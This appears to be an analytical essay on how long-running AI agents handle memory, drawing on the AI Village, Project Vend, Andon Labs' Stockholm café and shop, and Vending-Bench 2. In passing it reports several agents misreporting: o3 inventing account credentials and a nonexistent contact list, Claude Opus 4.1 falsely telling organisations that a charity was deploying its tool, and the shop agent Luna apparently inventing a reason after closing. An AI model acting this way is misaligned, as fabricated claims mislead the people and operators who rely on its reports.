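The records in this benchmark averaged 57,000 tokens, short enough for a model to read in full. An agent that has worked for weeks usually can't read its whole record. Without notes, it may see only a window of recent events, and notes could be much better than that even when they are worse than a full record. The gains from added memory in *EcoGym*'s vending task are consistent with this.

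Full records also become harder to use as they grow. When Zhao and colleagues generated records of different lengths, accuracy with the full text fell considerably beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's accuracy stayed about the same up to 128,000.

Anthropic reported that combining its memory tool with context editing improved performance by 39% over a baseline on an internal set of search tasks. Context editing alone improved it by 29%. Anthropic did not describe the baseline or report a result for the memory tool alone.

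If both figures are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by

1.39 ÷ 1.29 − 1 ≈ 8%.

Most of the gain therefore came from clearing old text. Some of it may have come from agents that would otherwise have run out of room in the context window. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing let agents finish tasks that would have failed for lack of room, and it cut token use by 84%.

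Search tasks are also a poor guide to how much notes would help an agent that runs a shop. An agent that discards a web page too soon can search again, but if a shop agent loses its record of a promise to a customer, it may have no way to find out that it made one.

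## Can summaries and resets carry an agent for months?

The agents in the AI Village have worked from their own notes since April 2025, which makes them some of the longest-running agents. Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents, now working eight hours a day, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. They have kept track of their identities and current work through thousands of resets, but they have also repeated finished work and held on to false beliefs for months.

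### The memory cycle

After about 40 actions, such as clicks, commands or messages, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate. The agent writes down whatever it wants to remember from its current context, and the scaffold adds this entry to the end of its memory. A fresh session then begins with the updated memory in the prompt. The agent has to rewrite its memory only when it exceeds a maximum length:

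```
repeat:
    context = instructions + memory + recent events
    agent takes about 40 actions
    memory  = memory + new entry
    if length(memory) > maximum:
        memory = agent's shorter rewrite, at least 7,500 characters
```

The lower limit stops an agent from deleting almost all of its memory in one rewrite. *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary by AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut a memory of about 13,500 characters to 4,000. The scaffold rejected the attempt and required at least 7,500 characters, or about 1,250 words.

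Most consolidations only add text, so a fact stays in the memory word for word until the next forced rewrite. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 358,414 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, enough for about 9,000 consolidations. If each had rewritten the whole memory, a fact with a 99.9% chance of surviving one rewrite would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving them all.

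An agent keeps its memory when the goal changes. The instructions in every prompt include a reminder of the current goal, so the agent doesn't need its memory for that. Binksmith describes a tool for searching older events. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model answers it using the full chat transcript for that period. Kozobarich observes that even with this tool, the agents make little use of their past. They write guides that nobody reads and rediscover lessons they have already written up.

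### What lasted and what disappeared

Much of the record of what happened and when comes from AI Digest's summaries of each goal. Claude models write these summaries without seeing what the agents did in their computer sessions. According to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the public archive of transcripts, the summaries contain inaccuracies. They are reliable enough to show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often.

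In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory still contained its name, its current goal, its main collaborators and a detailed account of recent mistakes. It also listed four literary works, all begun since mid-October. *Echoes of the Real*, a serial of thousands of chapters that Gemini had started in July, was not on the list. The serial may have appeared elsewhere in the memory, but recent work seems to have displaced older work.

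The agents that forgot their Twitter accounts lost something harder to recover than a coding project. An agent may come across a forgotten project's files again or hear about them from another agent, but nothing in its daily work is likely to remind it of an account it no longer uses.

Agents also forget what they have just done. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 answered comments on its new blog that it had already answered, on 27 November 2025. Davis had asked it in a comment whether following instructions made it gullible. Opus 4.5 replied and told the other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then searched its own blog for the comment, could not find it, and announced that it did not exist. Opus 4.5 misread a page on the blogging site, concluded that it had imagined its reply, and replied again. It then found the first reply, written 34 minutes before the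 second, but still published a post about its supposed hallucination. It had abandoned a correct account because another agent disagreed.

Six months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent another agent the same check-in about six times, according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). The message referred to day 417 of the Village, and the other agent kept explaining that it was still day 416.

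### False beliefs

Kozobarich distinguishes forgetting from a second problem, in which an agent remembers a conclusion but not the doubts that came with it. OpenAI's o3 often filled gaps with invented data, such as a name and password for a Twitter account. Tekofsky suggests in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that as o3 compressed its memory, it lost the information that the data was invented. In spring 2025, o3 convinced the other agents that the group had a contact list of 93 people. The list never existed, and each agent spent more than eight hours searching for it.

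Keeping the contrary evidence in memory doesn't always help. In autumn 2025, the charity Heifer International rejected a tool that the agents had built to check people's eligibility for benefits. Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and another agent's claim that Heifer had endorsed the tool. Both were in every prompt, yet Opus 4.1 went on to tell other organisations that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

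Some false beliefs began when a tool failed without an error message. In February 2026, agents discovered that several uploads to GitHub, a site for storing code, had failed, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). Around the same time, they learned that anyone could publish websites through GitHub, correcting what AI Digest describes as a year-old belief that they lacked permission.

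More often, agents blamed their tools for their own mistakes. During one week in September 2025, they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported, according to AI Digest. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded such mistakes in its memory as bugs, which led it to treat the next misclick as another bug. By June 2026 it believed that an adversary controlled its computer. This belief had some basis in real faults, since an administrator had traced an earlier case of "active sabotage" to a broken tool.

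On 22 June, AI Digest asked the other agents to help. They persuaded Gemini to run two basic network tests, and when both worked, Gemini formally retracted its theory, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, so consolidation had preserved it at first. Gemini resumed work on the Village's goals, but it performed no better and kept blaming its tools, now citing bugs instead of an adversary. AI Digest's later profile adds that the retraction did not hold for long.

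### What researchers have counted

Researchers could use the archive's roughly 165,000 memory records and dated log of scaffold changes to trace how particular facts disappear, but the counts published so far mostly measure other things. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 1 in 1,700) in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did. This count excludes cases like o3's, in which the agent had forgotten that its data was invented.

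One of the agents, Claude Fable 5.1, studied 17 months of logs and found that 1,574 automated chat messages produced no lasting change, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*. But a single edit to the agents' standing instructions raised their use of comments marked with # from 0% to 78% in three days.

Memory could explain the difference, because a chat message disappears at a reset unless the agent writes it down, while standing instructions are included in every prompt. But the request in the edit may also have been easier to follow, since adding a comment takes a few characters, while many of the automated messages were instructions to stop idling.

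### The day 419 exercise

On 25 May 2026, day 419, the agents received a one-day goal, "Improve your memory!" The message explained the consolidation cycle and said they could not change it. It suggested reading current research and thinking back to times when their memory had helped or fallen short. It also said they could set up external memory, which they would "have to then remember to use".

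In both chat rooms, agents adopted nearly the same design, a short index in their internal memory that pointed to files on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly cut its memory to 500 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 823, reductions of more than 90%. These figures seem to conflict with the scaffold's rules, because adding an entry cannot shorten a memory and a forced rewrite must leave about 1,250 words. They may describe only the new indexes.

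The agents' agreement on this design is weak evidence that it is the best one. AI Digest calls the agreement independent, but the agents shared chat rooms and had all received the same suggestion to consider external memory. Claude Opus 4.6 also based its version on MemGPT, a published system that moves text between the context window and outside storage.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the most useful observation, that "rules in memory don't run themselves." The week before, it had reviewed other agents' videos and sent the same feedback twice, even though its memory included an instruction to check recent events for its own messages first. Its memory had worked well for tracking unfinished tasks but had twice failed to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 decided to turn its rules into steps that it would carry out at fixed points. For example, it would replace a general rule against duplicates with a search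 of recent messages before sending each new one.

GPT-5.5 agreed, and proposed turning any rule that guards against a costly mistake into a checklist, a script or an action with a definite trigger. It wrote a script that required a note with four fields before each chat message and blocked duplicates. Opus 4.7 split its principles between two files, one with seven rules to read every session and one for occasional use that described the failures behind those rules. It also wrote tests for whether it could retrieve what it had stored, and these caught real defects.

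In *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a small calligraphy business that uses several AI agents reports that when the agents broke a rule, it was nearly always already in their context. Adding more rules may make the problem worse. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which covers months of software development with AI agents, says that people learn to skim reminders that are only sometimes relevant, and that agents plausibly do the same.

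The scripts have a similar weakness, because an agent still has to remember to run them, even though it no longer has to remember how to check for duplicates. The Village's chat tool is part of the scaffold, which the agents could not change, so a script on an agent's own computer cannot stop a message unless the agent runs it first. If the scaffold ran the same check before sending any message, the agent would not have to remember to run it.

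### Did it help?

The exercise took more than 15 agents a four-hour working day. Binksmith says the Village costs about $10,000 a month to run, so the day cost nearly $500. AI Digest complains in its summary that the agents spent enormous numbers of actions building memory systems rather than using them. Using the new systems also takes actions. An agent that opens three files at the start of each session uses 3 of its 40 actions, or 7.5%, before it does any work.

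No one seems to have measured whether the agents forgot less afterwards, and they moved on to new goals the next day. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run tests over more than 28 sessions that week. According to AI Digest, it found that plain facts always survived consolidation, while patterns survived 65–75% of the time. But Haiku ran these tests itself, over a few days, and made no comparison to its earlier notes.

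The new designs also depended on an outside service. AI Digest reports that GitHub suspended the Village's accounts on 18 June, less than four weeks later, temporarily blocking all uploads. During the block, an agent that kept its main memory on GitHub could not update it there, but could still save entries in the Village's own memory.

The best sign that procedures help comes from Claude Opus 5, which joined later and spent months disproving mathematical conjectures. In mid-October 2026, it reported that a check for duplicates had saved it "for the 46th time", after finding that it had already disproved the next two conjectures on its list. It had recently passed 400 disproofs, so the check had caught roughly one repeat for every nine results. Without the check, Opus 5 would presumably have wasted a good deal of work or counted some results twice.

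The check did not catch everything. Within ten days, Opus 5 announced a disproof, then withdrew it within the hour after finding that it had already counted the same result months earlier. In September it had admitted to ignoring a lesson in its own notes, much as Opus 4.7 had in May. AI Digest does not connect Opus 5's check with the day 419 exercise, and Opus 5 may have developed the check independently.

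Researchers could use the archive for a better test by comparing how often each agent sent duplicate messages in the month before and the month after 25 May, and checking the log of scaffold changes to rule out other causes. They would also have to account for the change of goals, since a week of reviewing videos gives an agent more chances to repeat itself than a week of writing poems.

### Two agents with the same model

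The Village's operators added a second Claude Opus 4.5, running in a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to find out whether their own scaffold was holding the agents back. Binksmith reports that over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. They concluded that their scaffold was unlikely to be hiding much of the models' general ability.

The two agents probably worked in sessions of very different lengths. The archive holds about 300 sessions from agents in the Claude Code scaffold, averaging about 800 messages each, while the Village's ordinary computer sessions average about 31 turns. Messages and turns are different units, but the gap suggests that frequent resets did not obviously cripple Opus 4.5.

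This is still an informal impression of one agent in each scaffold. The operators gave no score, and they would probably have missed a modest difference. If one agent completed 60% of its tasks and the other 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 400 comparable tasks per agent. The scaffolds also differed in more than memory, so better memory in one could have made up for worse tools.

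The two agents also had different experiences. In a game where agents tried to identify a saboteur, the others voted out the Claude Code agent after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents let their vote stand, and one wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Each agent's later performance partly reflected how the group treated it.

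### Help from outside the notes

The Village has tested many models over a long period of real time, but its usual weekly goals rarely require an agent to remember details from months before. An agent there can usually leave last month's project behind, unlike a shop agent that has to honour an old promise to a customer. Village agents also get help from people, who typically send one to four messages a week to steer them, and from other agents, who use the chat to point out mistakes. But the chat can also spread errors, as it did with o3's contact list, so its overall effect on memory is unclear. Tekofsky reports that in a few experiments, an agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole group.

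From July to November 2026, each agent kept an individual goal for up to four months, which put more strain on memory. Opus 5 finished with about 480 disproofs and a public record of its retractions. It published programs that check its counterexamples, so it could verify old results without relying on a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced thousands of chapters and poems, but it relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to catch continuity errors and repeated titles. It rewrote one poem, "The Financier", at least 23 times. The two agents differed in both model and task, so it is unclear which mattered more.

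A controlled experiment gives another reason to be cautious about repeatedly rewriting notes. In Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 turned correct solutions to visual puzzles into written lessons and kept revising them. Using these lessons, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. The damage could be much smaller in the Village, where agents rewrite their notes less often and mostly record facts and plans rather than general lessons. But the Village has no agent without memory for comparison.

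Tekofsky points out that each model usually has only one agent and one memory, so it is hard to tell a model's habits from those its notes have reinforced. A second Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory might never have come to believe in an adversary. When AI Digest gave o3 a fresh memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, o3 again invented a name and password when it got stuck. Its habit of inventing data therefore did not depend on its old notes, although a later summary could still make the invention look like a fact.

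## How much did better tools and procedures help the real shops?

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs rebuilt the agent's tools while its job stayed much the same, which allows a before-and-after comparison that is hard to make in the AI Village. The shop did far better after the change. But in 2026, the agents running Andon Labs' two newer shops still lost track of orders, schedules and their own rules.

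### The first phase

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the original shop under the name Claudius. It could search the web, write to customers on Slack, change prices at the checkout and keep notes on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow. It also had an email tool, but its messages went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products, and it set up a pre-order service when an employee suggested one. It still lost money, most steeply after it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic named learning and memory as "substantial challenges" in this phase.

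Several of Claudius's reported mistakes had little to do with memory. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost.

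The discount codes that Claudius abolished and brought back within days are harder to classify. It had been offering Anthropic staff 25% off, and an employee put their share of its customers at 99%. If all of them used the discount, the shop received on average

1 − 0.25 × 0.99 ≈ 75%

of its listed prices. An item that cost $2 and was priced at $2.50 would have brought in about $1.88, a loss of 12 cents.

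If Claudius forgot its decision to stop offering discounts, a line in every prompt would have reminded it. If it remembered but gave in to the next customer, it needed a firmer rule, or someone else to approve discounts. Removing the discount codes from the checkout would have helped in both cases, though Claudius could still have lowered a price by hand.

### Facts the agent no longer had to remember

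Anthropic thought that many of these mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, and phase two added a good deal of it. Some of the new tools changed how Claudius got the facts it needed. With notes, an agent has to save a fact and later think of looking it up. A tool can instead display the fact whenever the agent does something for which it matters, as in this invented example:

```
read("cube_cost")   → nothing, if the agent never saved it
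list_stock()        → tungsten cube | 12 in stock | paid $60 | price $50
```

In phase two, according to Anthropic, Claudius could always see in its inventory system what it had paid for each item. An agent that opens such a list only to count its cubes will also see if it is selling them at a loss. This would not have exposed the problem with the discount codes, because an item that cost $2 and is priced at $2.50 looks profitable unless the list also shows the price after the discount.

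The other changes relieved Claudius of different things, and each left room for error:

| Change | What Claudius no longer had to remember | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Who ordered what, from which supplier, and when it is due | Claudius does not record an order or look it up |
| Purchase cost shown with the stock | What it paid for each item | It sells below cost anyway |
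| Reminders | To return to a task later | It never sets the reminder |
| Payment links | To collect the money after ordering | It orders before the customer has paid |
| Required price and delivery checks | To research a product before quoting | It misjudges what it finds |
| Separate branches for conversations | Which of many customers wanted what | One branch does not learn what another has decided |

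The customer database is closest to ordinary notes, since Claudius had to fill it in and consult it. Its advantage is that a missing detail, such as an order's delivery date, can show up as an empty field, whereas the agent might not notice the omission in a free-text note. Payment links let Claudius collect money before it placed an order. They would also have spared it typing out payment details, which it had once made up.

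Anthropic counts the required checks among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product in phase one, Claudius tended to immediately offer a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits became longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. The comparison is apt because each request triggered the check, so Claudius did not have to remember that its last few guesses had been too low.

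These checks were still instructions that a model could ignore. Spending had a stricter safeguard because, in December 2025, Claudius still could not pay for anything itself and had to go through a person for every purchase.

The branches dealt with the crowding of many conversations into one context. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent might have ten Slack conversations open at once and had to jump between their orders and research. In the new version, several branches of Claudius worked in parallel, each with a context specialised for its own conversation, and they shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be talking to one agent. This keeps one customer's order from getting mixed up with another's. But if one branch decided to abolish discounts, the decision would apply to the others only if it reached the shared memory.

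Backlund also described a problem that arises when agents read each other's messages too late. By the time of the 2026 interview, the agents could buy things from Amazon themselves. Seymour Cash, Claudius's manager, told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not see the message until it had paid. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Better notes would not have helped, because the message arrived while Claudius was already acting on older information.

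### Did the shop make money?

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. But Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

The effect of the new manager, Cash, is harder to judge. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving things away, and afterwards discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash also turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, so it refused roughly one in nine.

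Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic reports these changes only as proportions, so their net effect in dollars is unknown, but the shop could easily have lost more on refunds and credits than it saved on discounts. If it had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, cutting discounts by 80% would have saved $160, while tripling refunds would have cost an extra $200. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

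Cash told Claudius in one message not to set any price with a margin under 50%. An item bought for $2 and sold for $4 just meets this rule, but a 25% discount would lower the price to $3 and the margin to 33%. Software could have blocked such a sale automatically. Anthropic had instead given the job to Cash, a second copy of the same model, and found that it had many of the same blind spots as Claudius.

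The same message shows why an agent should not have to keep its own accounts. It listed a quarterly sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The error made no practical difference, but a tool that calculated the gap from the sales records would have avoided it.

Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, was a more successful addition. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit.

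### Which change deserves the credit?

Nobody can tell from these results how much of the improvement came from better memory, because too much changed at once. Claudius moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic and Andon Labs kept revising its prompts and tools. Its customers, Anthropic's staff, grew tired of pressing it for deals. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from engraved tungsten cubes but didn't change how Claudius worked.

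By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven vending machines at AI and technology companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. A newer model and a manager were evidently not enough to change this, since many of the failures in the report involve Sonnet 4 and one group of agents had already worked under a CEO for months.

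In the most expensive example, an agent running on Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck and store credits worth $50 each. A customer asked for 1,000 of the credits. Although every fact it needed was in the conversation, the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 in credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought.

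When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. The agent could already estimate the costs, so a required check before each sale might have prevented the losses without improving its memory. This supports Anthropic's view that procedures mattered a great deal.

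Andon Labs did find some failures that fit the lost-information explanation. Agents occasionally gave customers false information about their orders, which could happen because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or because the agent failed to check with a tool. Andon Labs did not report how often each occurred. It did report that agents gave discounts they had been explicitly told not to give, and that reminding them of the profit goal helped keep them on track. As in Serval's counting experiment, repeating something the model had already been told could affect what it did.

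Most of the failures Anthropic describes from phase two were errors of judgement, and a customer database would not have corrected the three below. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO's name, Claudius accepted one person's claim to be voting on behalf of an entire part of the company.

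Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit both the old and the new set-up. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and their machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The improvement in Anthropic's offices was therefore probably due in part to customers no longer trying so hard to exploit the agent.

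### Andon Market

Luna, the agent at Andon Market, started with advantages that Claudius lacked in phase one. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in phase two. Fortune reports that Andon Labs' 2026 shops each have a lead agent with sub-agents for buying, customers and logistics. Petersson told Latent Space that basically the same agent runs the vending machines, the shop and the café. But Luna has a corporate card, so a human no longer checks every purchase.

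The shop's losses are weak evidence about Luna's memory, because rent, wages and the checkout process also affect profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. The staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of a *New York Times* report, so one worker's eight-hour shift adds about $180. The shop must therefore earn about $430 a day above the cost of its goods to break even. Customers must also phone Luna to complete a purchase, which Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says is Andon Labs' choice and not a technical necessity. Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU, but had made none by mid-August.

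Luna's scheduling failures are more informative. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, reports that Luna got the staffing wrong the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Luna also planned too few staff for a busy weekend and changed the schedule after talking to the team. Neither account shows whether Luna forgot something or planned badly.

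A clearer case came later, when the shop stayed closed at weekends. Luna explained that it wanted to give the team a break during the early phase, but its scheduling tool showed that it had assigned people to work on those days. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had lost track of the tool and started managing everything in its own text files, which became a mess. After speaking with employees, it seems to have decided not to open and come up with a reason afterwards.

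Luna could have retrieved the correct schedule with one tool call, but it had to remember that the tool existed. Claudius, by contrast, saw its purchase costs without asking for them. A scaffold that put the week's schedule into every prompt would have shown Luna that its own files conflicted with the schedule. Luna could still have chosen to close, but it would have known that staff were due to work.

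The orders are harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) drew attention to the candles, and a worker quoted in the *New York Times* report said that Luna kept ordering them in every size, scent and shape. If Luna had forgotten its earlier orders, it might have bought the same candle twice. The variety suggests instead that Luna misjudged what the shop needed, although a forgetful buyer could also pick a different candle each time. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, which looks like misjudgement.

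### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

The attendance policy that Luna lost track of was in a staff handbook it had written itself. Luna had earlier added stricter phone rules to the handbook after a security camera showed an employee on the phone during a slow hour, according to Claw Times, citing NBC News. The handbook later "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna took weeks to act on the policy.

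Lost information explains part of this delay, since Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs had pointed it back to its own rules. But Luna had information about the lateness, and had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, Stan reports. The worker was late for 74% of their shifts, which a manager could recognize as a problem without a handbook. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

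When Andon Labs reminded Luna of the policy, it also asked Luna to assess whether the worker was still a good fit, which could have led to the dismissal even without the policy. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that a manager told Luna the policy had to be enforced, and that Luna initially proposed only a formal warning. To find out what the lost policy contributed, Andon Labs would have had to show Luna the text without comment, for example by including it in the prompt each time someone clocked in late. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's final recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

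### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reported for the Associated Press that Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. Mona bought far too much bread on some days and on others missed the bakeries' deadline, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu.

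Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the ordering problems were probably due to Mona's limited context window. She said that once an old order had dropped out of the window, Mona completely forgot about it. This is the most direct statement of the lost-information explanation that anyone at Andon Labs has made about a real shop, but Petersson gave no evidence from Mona's records.

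The explanation fits some of the orders better than others. It would account for the 6,000 napkins if Mona bought them in several batches, each time unaware of the previous one, but not if Mona ordered them all at once. It does not fit the missed deadlines well, because a bakery's deadline recurs daily and so is not really an old fact, and a daily reminder would be enough to prevent Mona from missing it.

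Other purchases were errors of judgement. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona may not have known about the missing stove at first. But when the staff told it they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also noticed and remembered that fresh tomatoes were spoiling, but it chose a bad solution and ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches.

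An ordering tool could have displayed the relevant facts before it sent anything:

```
order("napkins", 2000)
→ Not sent. In stock: 3,500. On the way: 2,000. Used last week: 300.
  Send anyway?
```

With these invented figures, Mona would see that it already had more than four months' supply. The message would work whether Mona had forgotten its earlier orders or never thought to check them. The message would not have stopped the order for canned tomatoes, because the tool would have shown none in stock.

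A larger context window would be a more expensive remedy than a line of stock figures, which costs almost nothing. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the revenue. Ten purchases of $5 would bring in $50. At Anthropic's price for Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens, that would pay for ten readings of a full million-token window, before any discount for caching. Gemini's prices differ, but a café this quiet cannot afford to have its agent reread months of history whenever someone orders bread.

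### Agents that choose their own tools

In Project Vend, people watched Claudius fail and then built tools to prevent the same failures. Andon Labs left more to the agents in its newer shops. Brooks reports that Mona's instructions were to work out the operational details itself and to ask for new tools if it needed them. This bare set-up suits the founders, who want to see where such agents fail, but it makes these shops a poor test of how well an agent could do with good tools.

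Backlund told Latent Space that, in Andon Labs' tests, models were very bad at understanding which tools they needed. Petersson added that they seemed good at writing tools for other people but not for themselves. When Andon Labs let models build their own tools for a business similar to the one in Vending-Bench, the models designed complicated inventory systems with features they did not need. They also tended to build everything at the start instead of improving a simple version as problems came up.

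The founders gave no figures, and Backlund thought this weakness was very likely to change. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.7 showed some ability of this kind when it wrote tests for its own memory files that caught real defects, but it did so on a day set aside for improving memory.

An agent in the middle of a working day has a harder time noticing that it has forgotten something, because forgetting leaves few traces in its context. The baristas can see the shelf of surplus goods, which they named the "Hall of Shame". Mona can't tell an order that has dropped out of its context window from one it never placed. It would have to notice the repeated deliveries, or hear about them from the staff, before it had a reason to ask for a list of past orders.

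One of the podcast's hosts suggested giving a model a basic set of tools and letting it adapt them, because he thought it would be better at that than at starting from nothing. Luna's scheduling shows a risk in that approach, since Luna replaced a working tool with something worse. An agent could safely add its own files if the scaffold kept the official schedule in view and the shop's opening hours changed only when the agent edited that schedule.

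## What improved between model generations?

Project Vend's models and tools changed at the same time, so its results cannot show what a newer model would have done with the old tools. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, runs every model in the same scaffold, so model generations are easier to compare. The best score almost tripled in the first ten months, but some of that gain may come from better trading rather than better coherence.

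### A year in the same scaffold

The agent starts with the same money and pays the same daily fee as in the first test, but it now has a simulated year to make money. Its score is its bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count.

Andon Labs made the job harder, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal after agreeing to it, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent therefore has more to remember, such as which suppliers cheated it and what prices the others agreed to.

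According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the benchmark, the scaffold trims the context at 69,000 tokens, or about 52,000 words. Many of the newer models accept a million tokens but can use at most 7% of that here, so larger context windows cannot explain the rise in scores.

Andon Labs gives the length of a run as "60-100 million tokens in output". The figure almost certainly counts every token the model processed, most of which were input. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the API fees for one run at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $476 for Claude Opus 5.5. Their output prices are $50 and $20 per million tokens, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Even if all the input had been free, those fees would have bought at most

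810 ÷ 50 ≈ 16 million and 476 ÷ 20 ≈ 24 million

output tokens.

The figure of 60 to 100 million tokens is plausible as a count of tokens processed. A run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If half of them come from the model, as in the first Vending-Bench, it makes 1,500 to 3,000 calls. Sixty million tokens over 1,500 calls is 40,000 per call, and 100 million over 3,000 is about 33,000. Both averages fit a context that repeatedly grows to 69,000 tokens and is cut back. According to the same summary, the simulation also charges the agent $100 per million output tokens, so 60 million output tokens would cost $6,000, or twelve times its starting money.

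### Scores since November 2025

At the launch, Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged $3,839. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By late September, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among more than 60 models with $15,515.

| Family | Average final balance |
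|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 4.8: below $7,343; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428; 6 Astra: $15,515 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |

Opus 4.8 earned at least a third less than the version before it. It was not in the top ten in September, which sets an upper limit on its earnings.

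Andon Labs fits a straight line to the scores and finds an increase of $822 a month, with an *R*² of 0.95, so the points lie close to the line. But the fit includes only models that set a record when they came out, so the line had to slope upward, and it leaves out setbacks such as Opus 4.8. Small differences between models also mean little, because the leaderboard gives a margin of error of more than $1,000 on each score. Opus 5, for example, beat Opus 4.7 by $245.

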